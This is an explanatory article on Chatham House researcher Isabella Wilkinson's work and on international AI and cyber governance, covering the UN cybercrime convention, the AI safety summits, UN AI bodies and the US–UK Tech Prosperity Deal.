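# Isabella Wilkinson on AI governance at Chatham House

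## Who is Isabella Wilkinson, and how did she come to AI governance?

Isabella Wilkinson is a research fellow at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, and a doctoral candidate in public policy at the University of Oxford. She writes about AI governance, meaning the laws, agreements, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. She came to it from cybersecurity and cybercrime, where diplomats were already arguing about many of the questions she now asks about AI, including who takes part in negotiations, whether states without the technology have any say, and what companies do when governments try to write rules together.

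### Chatham House and its Digital Society Programme

Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, dates from 1920. It holds no opinions of its own, so authors are responsible for the views and recommendations they publish under its name.

The rule is not absolute. During the UN negotiations on a cybercrime treaty, the institute submitted its own comments on the draft, which appear in a reading list from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Chatham House's *Digital Society Programme*, the page that introduces Wilkinson's department, blames the poor state of global technology governance on "rigid institutions, myopic policymaking and resource gaps". That is an opinion, though plenty of people in the field would agree with it.

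The programme studies how states and companies make rules for new technology, and where they disagree. Its subjects include AI, disinformation (false information spread to deceive), data security, the role of industry, and digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments). It also runs meetings where officials and companies can talk candidly. Its director, Alex Krasodomski, was previously research director at the British think tank Demos and co-founded an AI start-up, according to Chatham House's page on him.

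Much of the programme's thinking starts from the claim that power over technology has shifted to companies and to the few states that host them. The clearest example is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. A middle power, such as the United Kingdom, India or Singapore, is a state with real influence but far less AI capacity than the United States or China. The Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, most of which build no frontier AI. These are loose political labels, and India falls under both.

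Wilkinson works on the geopolitics of global technology governance, "specifically AI", as well as disinformation and new centres of decision-making power on technology, according to her Chatham House biography, *Isabella Wilkinson*. She has also been a guest author for Just Security, an American site on law and security policy.

Isabella Wilkinson could be confused with Rowan Wilkinson, who is a research associate in the same programme and has a background in humanitarian work, according to the Chatham House biography *Rowan Wilkinson*. Rowan is the first author of the March 2026 paper on crises and global AI rules that Isabella co-wrote, and the two have reviewed books for the same journal in consecutive issues.

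### From cyber policy to AI

Isabella Wilkinson took her first degree in international relations and history at the London School of Economics, and a master's in democracy and governance at Georgetown University in Washington. Like her degrees, her published work is non-technical, and it deals with who makes decisions and through which institutions.

Isabella Wilkinson worked as a research associate in Chatham House's International Security Programme, where she covered cybersecurity, cybercrime and gender, and she was on the editorial team of the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. According to a contributor's note in that journal, she joined a "35 Under 35" forum for future leaders, run by the Barcelona institute CIDOB and the bank Santander, in 2022 and was a visiting fellow at The Hague Program for International Cybersecurity in 2023. She co-chairs Women in International Security UK.

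The same note, written after her 2023 fellowship, already places her in the digital team. It describes her field as "cyberspace and technology", the online information environment, and responsibility and inclusivity, but does not mention AI by name. Her current biography puts AI first. She therefore seems to have moved into AI gradually, changing departments while still working broadly on cyber and technology governance, with AI later becoming the main part of her job.

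Her interview with Will Middleton, who headed cyber policy at the British foreign ministry, is a good sample of her earlier work. They discussed cybersecurity capacity building, which means helping other states acquire the skills, laws and institutions to protect their networks and investigate attacks on them. The journal's editorial, *From the editor* (2024), summarises the conversation. Middleton set out the principles that the United Kingdom wants such help to follow, and described how it works through international and regional initiatives and alongside companies and civil society. The interview is four pages long, according to RePEc, an index of research papers. Because it consists of an official explaining his own government's policy, it is useful for learning what the British government wanted to be seen doing but is weak evidence of whether the help worked.

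An article in the same issue by Nate Allen, Sherif Hashem and Elizabeth Kolade shows why countries would want the help. It looks at Egypt and Nigeria, where power, transport and other essential services increasingly run on computer networks. According to the editorial, many emerging economies have made little progress in protecting such systems. There is a similar problem with AI, where the states that lack capacity also lack most of the means of influencing the technology.

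The journal was also trying to make the field more diverse during this period. In March 2023 its editorial team published a manifesto on diversity and inclusion, and it then tried to find at least one referee for each manuscript who identified as a woman or non-binary. It also started a mentorship scheme for scholars from under-represented groups, which drew 38 applications for three places. The team reported a marked rise in the share of women among its authors but gave no figures, citing data protection law and limits on what it could collect, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the change. It is also unclear how much of this was due to Wilkinson, since her biography doesn't date her editorial role.

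In January 2025 the journal ran her review of a book about privacy on social media. Marwick (2023), in *The private is political*, argues that individuals cannot protect their privacy alone, because personal information spreads through networks of other people. Someone who never joins a social network can still appear on it in a friend's photographs or a cousin's uploaded contact list. On this view, telling people to check their settings leaves most of the problem unsolved, and the burden falls hardest on those with the most to lose from exposure, such as immigrants, the poor and victims of online harassment. Marwick treats privacy as a matter of social justice that calls for changes in law and technology. This is a different part of the field from state-to-state capacity building, but the underlying problem is similar, since each person's safety depends on other people's choices.

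### The UN cybercrime treaty

The largest piece of cyber diplomacy in these years was a UN treaty on cybercrime, which Chatham House's cyber policy team followed closely. An older agreement, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, dates from 2001, and 82 countries have joined it, including the United States. Russia helped prepare that convention but never signed it, saying it infringed national sovereignty. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*, an August 2026 explainer from the exiled Russian news outlet, Russia presented a rival draft at a forum of security chiefs in St Petersburg in 2016, took a text to the UN in 2017, and in December 2019 secured a General Assembly resolution calling for a new convention.

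Chatham House's *What is the UN cybercrime treaty and why does it matter?* (2023) distinguishes cyber-dependent crimes, such as ransomware, which require computer systems, from cyber-enabled crimes, such as fraud and identity theft, which are old offences that the internet has made faster and larger. States disagreed mainly over how many cyber-enabled crimes the treaty should include. The EU states, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia wanted very few, while Russia, China and several others wanted many. China proposed including the spread of false information that could cause serious social disorder. The institute warned that a long list would help repressive governments prosecute speech. It argued for specific human rights safeguards, principled help for states that lack the capacity to fight cybercrime, and a treaty that accounts for how the harms people suffer differ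 by gender.

The states that wanted a short list of offences largely won. Meduza describes a treaty on hacking and fraud, without the crimes of "extremism" and "subversion" that Russia had sought. Human rights language also survived. *The final call*, an account from Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime, records that Iran forced votes at the last session to remove several safeguards and lost every one. The General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024.

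Besides listing offences, the convention obliges each party to help the others collect electronic evidence. Each must be able to intercept internet traffic in real time and preserve it for at least 90 days, or have internet providers do so. Meduza points out that a state has to be able to act on individual requests, for example to monitor a particular user, but doesn't have to store everyone's traffic. When the treaty opened for signature, Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, published an argument that it is in essence a mutual legal assistance treaty, an agreement by which one country's investigators obtain evidence from another's, and that it covers all crimes, not just cybercrime. "All" is a slight overstatement, because the convention's full title refers to evidence of "serious crimes". But a government that failed to get an offence onto the list may still ask for foreign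 help in investigating it if the offence counts as serious, so campaigners who had concentrated on the list had reason to stay worried.

States began signing the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. The United Kingdom, France, Russia, China and Iran signed that day, Germany and Canada in mid-2026, and India, Norway and the Netherlands that September. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, according to the United Nations' *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*. On 4 December 2026, Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories and three ratifications; the United States had not signed.

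The three states that have ratified the treaty are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and each attached reservations, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Qatar declared that three articles do not bind it because they contradict Islamic law and its social values. Azerbaijan will treat some of the conduct as criminal only where it causes serious harm. None of the three accepts the clause that would send disputes to the International Court of Justice. The treaty does not yet bind any state, seven years after the resolution that started the process.

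Governments are already discussing additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a supplementary protocol. The old dispute has resumed and now includes AI. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China now wants to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. China also proposes that firms supplying advertising, technical support or payment services could be liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using those services. Russia's draft is broader still, with extremism offences and a catch-all clause for other unlawful acts that cause substantial harm.

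The opposing case is that using AI to commit a crime does not necessarily make it a different crime. The convention's wording is technology-neutral, so it can already cover fraud committed with an AI model. The United Kingdom wants states to show first that the convention is insufficient and then that no other international agreement fills the gap. Norway objects to new offences where the technology does not materially alter the nature, scale or impact of the act. This seems the stronger position, at least until someone identifies a serious harm that existing law cannot reach. A ban on AI-made falsehoods would also leave governments to decide what is false, which was the problem with China's earlier proposal.

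States have not settled who may attend the conference that will oversee the treaty. In January 2026 they failed to agree on how far non-governmental participants could take part. According to Anjum and Abdalla, states disagreed about how long accreditation should last, when outsiders may speak, and whether they may refer to the situation in a particular country.

### What her doctorate asks

Wilkinson's research at Oxford also concerns outsiders with a stake in international rules, in this case companies. The Blavatnik School of Government, the university's school of public policy, describes her topic as the "political economy of collective action among companies" in the international venues and institutions that make decisions on AI security. In other words, she studies when and why rival AI companies act together in those bodies.

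In a collective action problem, members of a group may all want some result, yet each does better if the others carry the burden. Suppose every frontier company would gain from a common rule on testing models before release, because a disaster at one firm would lead to harsh laws for all of them. Testing takes time, and a firm that skimps on it gets to market first, so each company has a reason to praise the rule in public and be slow to follow it in private. But there are very few frontier companies, and the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups organise more easily than large ones.

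It is also not obvious that the public should want them to succeed, since firms that can agree on a testing standard can also agree to lobby against a law. The practical question for governments is what makes companies cooperate. Voluntary forums will achieve little by themselves if companies cooperate only under threat of regulation. But if a shared fear of accidents is enough, governments can ask for more without legislating.

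Some of the institutions concerned are very new. An AI safety or security institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. The United Kingdom set up its institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. An AISI needs companies' cooperation to test models before release, which gives the companies bargaining power that software firms seldom had in the cybercrime talks. Wilkinson studies this while working for a programme that brings the same kinds of companies and officials together for private discussion. Readers of her work on industry should know that she has this valuable access.

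## What did Chatham House expect of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and was it right?

On 26 October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the country would set up an institute to test AI models. On 1 and 2 November he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Isabella Wilkinson appears to have published nothing about the summit under her own name at the time, but her colleagues at Chatham House wrote about it and were cautiously hopeful.

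By March 2026 she and three co-authors were much more pessimistic. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Rowan Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), they concluded that better-designed summits could not fix the problem because the main players want incompatible things.

### What happened at Bletchley

The summit focused on frontier AI, particularly the fear that people could use the most powerful models for dangerous purposes or that the models could behave in ways nobody anticipated. More than 150 officials, executives and academics attended, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The countries present, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI but did not oblige anyone to take specific action. *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley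 Park* (2023) calls the declaration a landmark agreement, though it was published by the UK government, which hosted the summit and had reason to praise the outcome.

Sunak also announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their models, though Perrigo (2023) noted in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that there were few details.

China's presence was controversial. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* says that Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's party, asked him in a letter to reconsider the invitation and work with allies instead. Sunak replied that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage the leading AI powers. The same argument came up again three years later.

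### What Chatham House hoped for

Olivia O'Sullivan, who directs Chatham House's UK in the World Programme, chaired its public discussion a week before the summit. She had already made the case for the summit in *AI Safety Summit* (O'Sullivan, 2023), an article in the institute's magazine that called for Britain to become a problem-solver in the global effort on AI governance.

*The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published on the day of Sunak's announcement, was Chatham House's fullest statement of what it expected. It predicted that the summit would not produce a new international regulatory framework, but said the event could still succeed if it gave states a shared understanding of the major risks, offered ways to help governments that know little about AI, and started a process in which the Global South and other states without much AI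 capacity had a real voice. Chatham House also wanted momentum after the summit. It said a good sign would be another AI power agreeing to host the next one, or a hosting partnership with countries that lack AI capacity.

What might eventually come out of such a process? Chatham House went through four existing models.

One model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors access to the materials needed for nuclear power. Chatham House published a comment in June 2023 arguing that the nuclear model does not suit AI. By October it was reporting the objection that inspectors would find AI's inputs harder to control than the highly specific materials nuclear power requires.

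The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) checks the rules that each state enforces at home and certifies whether the state meets international standards. Under a similar system for AI, a small group of countries would adopt minimum standards and then restrict AI trade with states outside the group, giving those states a commercial reason to join. This would work only if the group had something outsiders needed. A group without the United States or China would cut itself off from the best models.

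Chatham House thought the new UK institute might be the precursor of a body for AI similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which advises governments on the state of climate science. Such a body could tell governments how fast AI was advancing and how large the risks were. Critics of the IPCC complain that it is slow and that its findings are not binding.

The UN's working group on cybersecurity is more of an ongoing discussion. Chatham House credited it with getting governments to learn about the subject and take public positions on responsible behaviour, and with letting non-governmental groups contribute.

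Each of these involves a trade-off. A body that includes everyone moves slowly, and strongly enforced rules attract fewer members. Rules that name specific risks are harder to adapt when the risks change. Chatham House thought frontier AI made these trade-offs unusually difficult, because so few can build it but everyone may be exposed to its dangers.

### How the tests came out

Chatham House was right that no regulatory framework would emerge. This was a safe prediction, since the British government wasn't trying to get one.

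The summit did more for shared understanding than its critics gave it credit for. Governments at Bletchley backed an expert review of the science, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Keating (2026) mentions in *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India* that a new edition came out in early February 2026. So AI did get something like a climate panel, but in the form of a report; the UK institute did not become that panel. The 2025 edition sorted AI risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks (those that come from society's dependence on AI), and the four authors based their own crisis scenarios on that classification. Specialists therefore have a common vocabulary, but governments have made less progress, and the same four authors complain that allies and rivals disagree over basic facts.

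Help for governments that lack knowledge has been uneven. The UK has gained. In November 2026 its AI Security Institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government without its own technical staff would have had to rely on a company's word. But few other countries have an equivalent institute. Burnham announced only that month that he was opening its expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which suggests that much of the demand for such help was still unmet three years after Bletchley.

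Whether the Global South gained a voice depends on what counts as a voice. India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a Global South country. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American AI policy institute IAPS, records more than 20 heads of state and delegates from over 100 countries, compared with the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley. But attendance is weak evidence of influence, and people outside government had little influence at any of the summits. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* reports that civil society participation was limited at Bletchley, and that in Paris the working groups varied in impact and access to the main summit was restricted.

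Judged by the schedule of later summits, the 2023 summit did best on Chatham House's test of momentum. South Korea and France agreed to host the next ones, which was the sign Chatham House had asked for. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, CSIS, another Washington think tank, expected a small virtual summit in spring 2024 and a French one that autumn. The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, and the Paris one slipped to February 2025. Switzerland will host in 2027, according to Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, which is otherwise critical of the summits.

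The summits' stated focus changed from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi, by which time adoption and growth had taken up much of the agenda. The United Kingdom, which had started the series, did not sign the closing statement at the third summit, in Paris, and neither did the United States. At Bletchley, the South Korean science minister had called for an international AI organisation under the United Nations, but none of the later summits created one.

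Chatham House's hopes were mostly met, partly because it judged the summits by whether governments kept meeting and learning, not by whether any company built or released a model differently as a result. Some critics thought this was the wrong standard from the start. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, one contributor wrote that agreeing AI is risky "is no progress" and that Britain should begin by regulating AI at home.

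### Why better summits may not be enough

The October 2023 comment already mentioned most of the obstacles that the four authors describe in 2026, including US–China competition, private control of the technology and struggling post-war institutions. But in 2023 Chatham House thought a well-run diplomatic process might gradually work around them. The 2026 paper allows for limited coordination in narrow areas but treats binding agreement on frontier AI as close to impossible unless there is a crisis.

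The first reason is rivalry between the United States and China. Each expects advanced AI to bring economic and military advantages and fears that the other will develop it first. In its extreme form, this rivalry is a race to artificial general intelligence, which could give its owner a strategic lead no rival could match. A government that believes this will see a mutual slowdown mainly as a chance for the other side to cheat.

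The United States and China resist enforceable limits for different reasons. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it sees no reason to accept international constraints on them. At present it prefers to shield them from regulation altogether. China is concerned about verification. Checking compliance with an enforceable agreement may require giving outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so by agreeing to inspection China would risk exposing the technology it is racing to build.

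The argument about China seems stronger than the one about the United States. The US government can regulate American companies without a treaty, but not Chinese ones. If American leaders came to fear an AI accident in China as much as they fear China taking the lead in AI, they would have a reason to want an agreement that bound both sides. The paper shows why the two governments refuse limits now, and it calls such agreements untenable only "at present".

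The other barrier is the imbalance between companies and states. Outside China's state-directed laboratories, private firms make the most important decisions about AI, largely out of public view. The four authors give figures:

- The UK committed £100 million over two years to its institute in 2023, less than major AI companies spend in a week.
- The EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act.
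- Industry estimates put capital spending in 2026 by hyperscalers, the firms that run the largest data centres, at $527 billion.

The digital industry also reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, more than the UK had promised its institute for two years.

The comparison with data-centre spending is striking but a little unfair, because that money buys buildings and chips, many of which serve ordinary cloud customers, and a government doesn't need to own data centres to test AI models. The British figure is also out of date. The Prime Minister's Office says the latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but doesn't say how much of this is for testing.

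The more serious claim is that regulators have to rely on what developers tell them or choose to show them. Regulators mostly lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models independently, can't hire enough people who understand the models, and have no general power to make companies hand over training data or safety results. More money would help with computing power and staff but would not give regulators a legal right to that information. The early access that Sunak announced at Bletchley doesn't provide that right either, since it is voluntary and companies can withdraw it.

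### The case for meeting anyway

Summits can be useful without producing treaties. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) compares AI with the internet, which engineers designed without security in mind because nobody held a Bletchley-style conversation early enough, and which has been expensive to fix since. On this view, a summit is worthwhile if it gets governments to think about safety while the technology is still taking shape. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies also promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. The promises were voluntary, but they gave outsiders a standard to hold the companies to.

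Chatham House has objected more to the summits' format than to holding them. Indian officials expected 250,000 people in New Delhi, and *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that an event so crowded, with so many agendas, would probably not produce a meaningful governance agreement. It recommended working out solutions in smaller and regional groups, then using the big gatherings to spread them. The summit did end with a New Delhi Declaration, which had 89 signatories, including the United States and China, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a review by the consultancy DGA Group. But the review also noted a limited Chinese presence. New Delhi favoured breadth in the trade-off that Chatham House described in 2023.

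The United Kingdom will also lead the next attempt, when it takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027. Barker (2026) writes in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that the leaders' summit will be held in Manchester that November. Burnham wants the summit to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He announced this days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry that pays benefits. He said AI tools seemed to have enabled the attack.

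Alex Krasodomski, who co-wrote the March paper, supports the attempt. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published that December, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. His position is more hopeful than the paper's but doesn't reverse it, since the paper says this support is missing. The G20 does at least include both countries, and it is a much smaller group than the one that met in New Delhi.

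Getting Washington's agreement will be hard. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that a White House official said in September 2026 that the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham wants agreement that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. His plan may be loose enough to survive US opposition, because none of these aims obviously requires a new international body. Incident reporting looks like the easiest to agree on, because a government can do it without admitting outside inspectors. Independent checks would be much harder for China to accept if the experts came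 from abroad and asked to see the models.

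## Can countries outside the United States and China get a say over AI?

Every state has a seat at the United Nations, so governments without an AI industry tend to look there for influence. In 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity, who review the evidence on AI's effects and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, academics and civil society discuss policy.

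### What the UN can do

Isabella Wilkinson and her three co-authors take a mostly bleak view of these efforts in their March 2026 paper. They accept that UN meetings give governments a common language and a way to show they are willing to tackle a shared problem. But the UN generally can't override sovereign governments on technology. It also lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and spending cuts are making this worse.

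The need for consensus is another weakness, because negotiators tend to weaken a text until the most reluctant state accepts it. Critics said this happened with the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology. Consensus does let small states block a text, which they can't do when a club of rich countries writes one, but they gain little by blocking a text that no one has to obey.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A month later, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) assessed the result. Most countries have to choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Either way, they depend on technology they don't fully control and have little influence on the standards that come with it.

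The scientific panel gave the meeting a preliminary report on harms such as AI-generated child abuse material and environmental damage from data centres. The panel noted that nobody has robust ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents. It also found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument around the world, most of them voluntary and run by companies. With so many instruments, a small developer in, say, Nairobi may have to prove the same thing about a product several times to sell it in several markets.

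The Geneva meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Small coalitions would move first, and others could adopt what they produce. Some coalitions would pool computing power. Brazil's AI plan, for instance, supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African "AI factory" initiative develops models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies. Other coalitions would agree on standards for narrow problems such as detecting deepfakes. Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests that work in many languages.

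Chatham House suggests that states can agree on these measures even while tensions rise, because the measures are technical and not overtly political. This is probably right about documentation but less convincing about risk categories, since a state that considers online dissent a danger will want it listed as a risk, much as some states did with the UN cybercrime treaty.

The comment also offers the EU's AI Act as a good example of standards that others could adopt. According to the March paper, however, the EU's usual ability to set rules the world follows had yet to appear in AI, because many likely imitators had turned away from hard regulation or towards deals with Washington or Beijing. Common tests may spread more easily than the Act has, because they save developers money.

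Chatham House doesn't expect any of this to constrain the United States or China. It also doesn't expect the UN process to compete with the US-led Pax Silica initiative on AI supply chains or the China-led WAICO. The UN process may not even survive in a useful form. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue, so a new secretary-general can't abolish it but could neglect it.

### Poorer states and the next set of rules

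An AI crisis could hurt developing countries badly even if it began elsewhere. The four authors cite the 2008 financial crisis as a worrying precedent. It started in the American mortgage market and spread to countries that had no part in causing it. Those countries had little influence on the new financial rules because rich economies dominated most of the institutions that wrote them. The authors say that imposing rules on the excluded countries entrenched inequities that still exist.

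The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation after 2008, which gave more influence to large developing economies such as India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. But small developing economies didn't gain influence, and they are also the least able to investigate an AI failure themselves.

The paper proposes that international institutions add crisis planning to the technical help they already give such states. It also suggests regional crisis hubs, and shared facilities for monitoring AI systems and investigating their failures. If an AI system failed in the banks of a country with few specialists, its government could use such a facility to investigate the cause instead of taking the foreign supplier's word for it, and could bring its own evidence to any negotiation that followed. That is a more realistic route to influence than asking for a bigger role in drafting, because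 other governments have to respond to evidence.

But the authors don't say who would pay for the hubs, or whether poorer states would help run them. Another of their proposals is in tension with this one. They want international teams of experts who can respond quickly to an AI crisis, and think the most feasible start is among allies that already trust each other, such as the G7, the EU, the ASEAN states of Southeast Asia or the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners. This is sensible if speed matters most, but it would leave most of Africa and Latin America waiting for help from teams they don't belong to.

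The same paper notes that developing countries often care more about getting computing power and data than about writing their own rules. A government offered a crisis hub might reasonably ask for a data centre instead.

### The US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal

Middle powers have more to bargain with. They usually say they want AI sovereignty, a state's ability to develop, run and regulate AI in its own interest without depending on a foreign supplier. No state fully has it. Chatham House concluded in February 2026 that even the United States and China can't be self-sufficient in AI, because the supply chains are too interconnected. Other countries therefore have to decide how much dependence to accept and what to ask for in return.

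Isabella Wilkinson thinks the United Kingdom got too little from the Tech Prosperity Deal, which it and the United States announced on 16 September 2025. She argued this in *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?*, written for Just Security soon after the announcement. The deal covers nuclear power, quantum technology, data centres in designated "AI Growth Zones", and joint work on drug discovery and fusion energy. She says American firms promised $200 billion.

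Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, puts the pledges from technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave, at £31 billion (about $42 billion at the time), a fifth of the larger figure. The rest probably came from other kinds of investor, such as Blackstone, a private equity firm that Isabella Wilkinson lists among the participants.

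Wilkinson's argument depends on a distinction between "enabling" and "primary" capabilities. Enabling capabilities include a robust electricity grid, skilled people and an industrial base. They support the primary ones, which are access to advanced models and enough computing power to train and run them. The United Kingdom does well on talent and research. But the United States and China have the most powerful labs and over 90 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers, so a middle power can't hope to catch up on primary capabilities and has to decide how to position itself.

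Wilkinson describes three ways these countries can get a say. Taiwan and the Netherlands each dominate a niche in the supply chain, Taiwan by making advanced chips and the Netherlands by making the machines that print them. The EU pools resources in shared "AI factories". The United Arab Emirates sided with the United States and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the giant American data-centre project.

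The United Kingdom also picked a side, which Wilkinson finds unsurprising given its long alliance with Washington. She is surprised that it negotiated as if it were bound to be weak when it was relatively strong, with good universities, productive start-ups and valuable public data. She calls the result a "premature – but not irreversible" sacrifice of AI sovereignty.

She expects the harms to come gradually. American firms could crowd out British rivals or buy them, as Google bought the London AI lab DeepMind in 2014. The deal also refers to American companies' use of British datasets such as Biobank, a large store of health data. This reminds her of the National Health Service's 2023 contract with the American firm Palantir for a data platform. The British Medical Association called that contract "deeply worrying". She also worries that companies close to the Trump administration could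 start to set Britain's technology agenda. One example is Oracle, which promised $5 billion of AI infrastructure for the British government.

### The case for picking a side

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called the deal a "generational" advance in the relationship, with benefits for jobs, healthcare and science. Isabella Wilkinson and her three co-authors on the March paper offered a better defence a few months later in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval et al., 2026). The paper treats siding with a superpower as a respectable strategy and, for many middle powers, the most coherent one.

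Their reasoning is that a country that aligns with a superpower gets the best technology quickly and doesn't have to pay to invent it. The Emirates did this well, trading capital, energy and a useful location for access to advanced models and a place in the American data-centre network. But alignment makes a country vulnerable, since the superpower may change its priorities and the country may have to accept the superpower's standards.

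The February paper adds hedging to the three routes in the earlier article. A country that hedges buys from several foreign suppliers and builds its own systems only where independence matters most. Japan, for example, rents American cloud computing while investing in Japanese-language models for government. Hedging suits countries with enough experts to make incompatible systems work together, but it can annoy all of their suppliers.

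According to Chatham House's February paper, a country that aligns should do so on written terms that cover guaranteed access, control of data and the conditions under which either side may suspend the arrangement. It should also keep enough expertise at home to evaluate foreign systems, so that it can leave if the terms get worse. These conditions are a better test of the British deal than whether it made the country more dependent, since any version would have done that. The United Kingdom meets the expertise condition, thanks to its AI Security Institute, but does badly on terms because the deal rested on what Kirkwood describes as an informal memorandum of understanding.

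Events in spring 2026 seemed to favour the deal's defenders. Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too good at finding software flaws to release publicly, and gave it to 12 partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could secure their systems. The UK institute received access and published an evaluation in April. Most governments and central banks got no access, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The next such advance is also unlikely to come from outside the United States or China.

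The Tech Prosperity Deal probably had little to do with the British institute's early access, though. Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU after talks, and OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its cyber model, even though the EU had not picked a side as Britain had. The institute's skill at testing models is a more likely reason. If so, the lesson for other middle powers is to build a good institute, which is much cheaper than a data-centre programme.

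### What became of the deal

The deal ran into trouble almost at once because, according to Kirkwood, the two governments fell out over British restrictions on American farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes. They restarted talks in February 2026, but by late October they had not settled the tax and online safety disputes. Meanwhile, companies had abandoned some of their investment pledges, and much of the British public opposed the data centres the plan depended on.

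The tax at issue is small, at 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. When Isabella Wilkinson wrote her article, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had confirmed that the deal excluded the tax. The exclusion turned out to offer little protection, because Washington could still hold up the whole deal over the tax.

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in 2026, inherited the problem. Days before Burnham took office, British diplomats assured Trump officials that he wouldn't target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). Ventura (2026) reported in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* that in August the Trump administration warned that its threat of 100 per cent tariffs was "not a bluff",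 and London signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax. Even this won little goodwill, and in September Trump's trade envoy accused London of choosing "Brussels over America", according to Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026).

This counts against the claim that the United Kingdom negotiated from relative strength. It was strong in AI research, but the United States was bargaining with access to its market, and research strength does not protect a country from tariffs. Starmer's ministers may have understood this better than their critics did. However, the tax was still in force in October 2026, so the government had not given way.

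The other half of her conclusion, that the sacrifice was reversible, looks better. She feared that the deal would disappoint policymakers who wanted Britain to cooperate more closely with the EU on AI. Yet in June 2026 the business secretary, Peter Kyle, told a conference in Brussels that Britain and the EU should explore a technology partnership modelled on the American one (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). This was only a suggestion, but it shows that the option was still open. Britain also ended up less dependent than she feared, mainly because much of the promised investment did not arrive.

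In defence, by contrast, Burnham announced a new partnership with the United States on AI and autonomous systems on 22 September 2026, meant partly to help the two militaries work together. Three weeks later, Georgia Cole and Isabella Wilkinson (2026) wrote in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, published on the defence site War on the Rocks, that British reliance on American technology would continue. They report anxiety in Westminster that Washington could use a "kill switch" to disable systems that British forces depend on.

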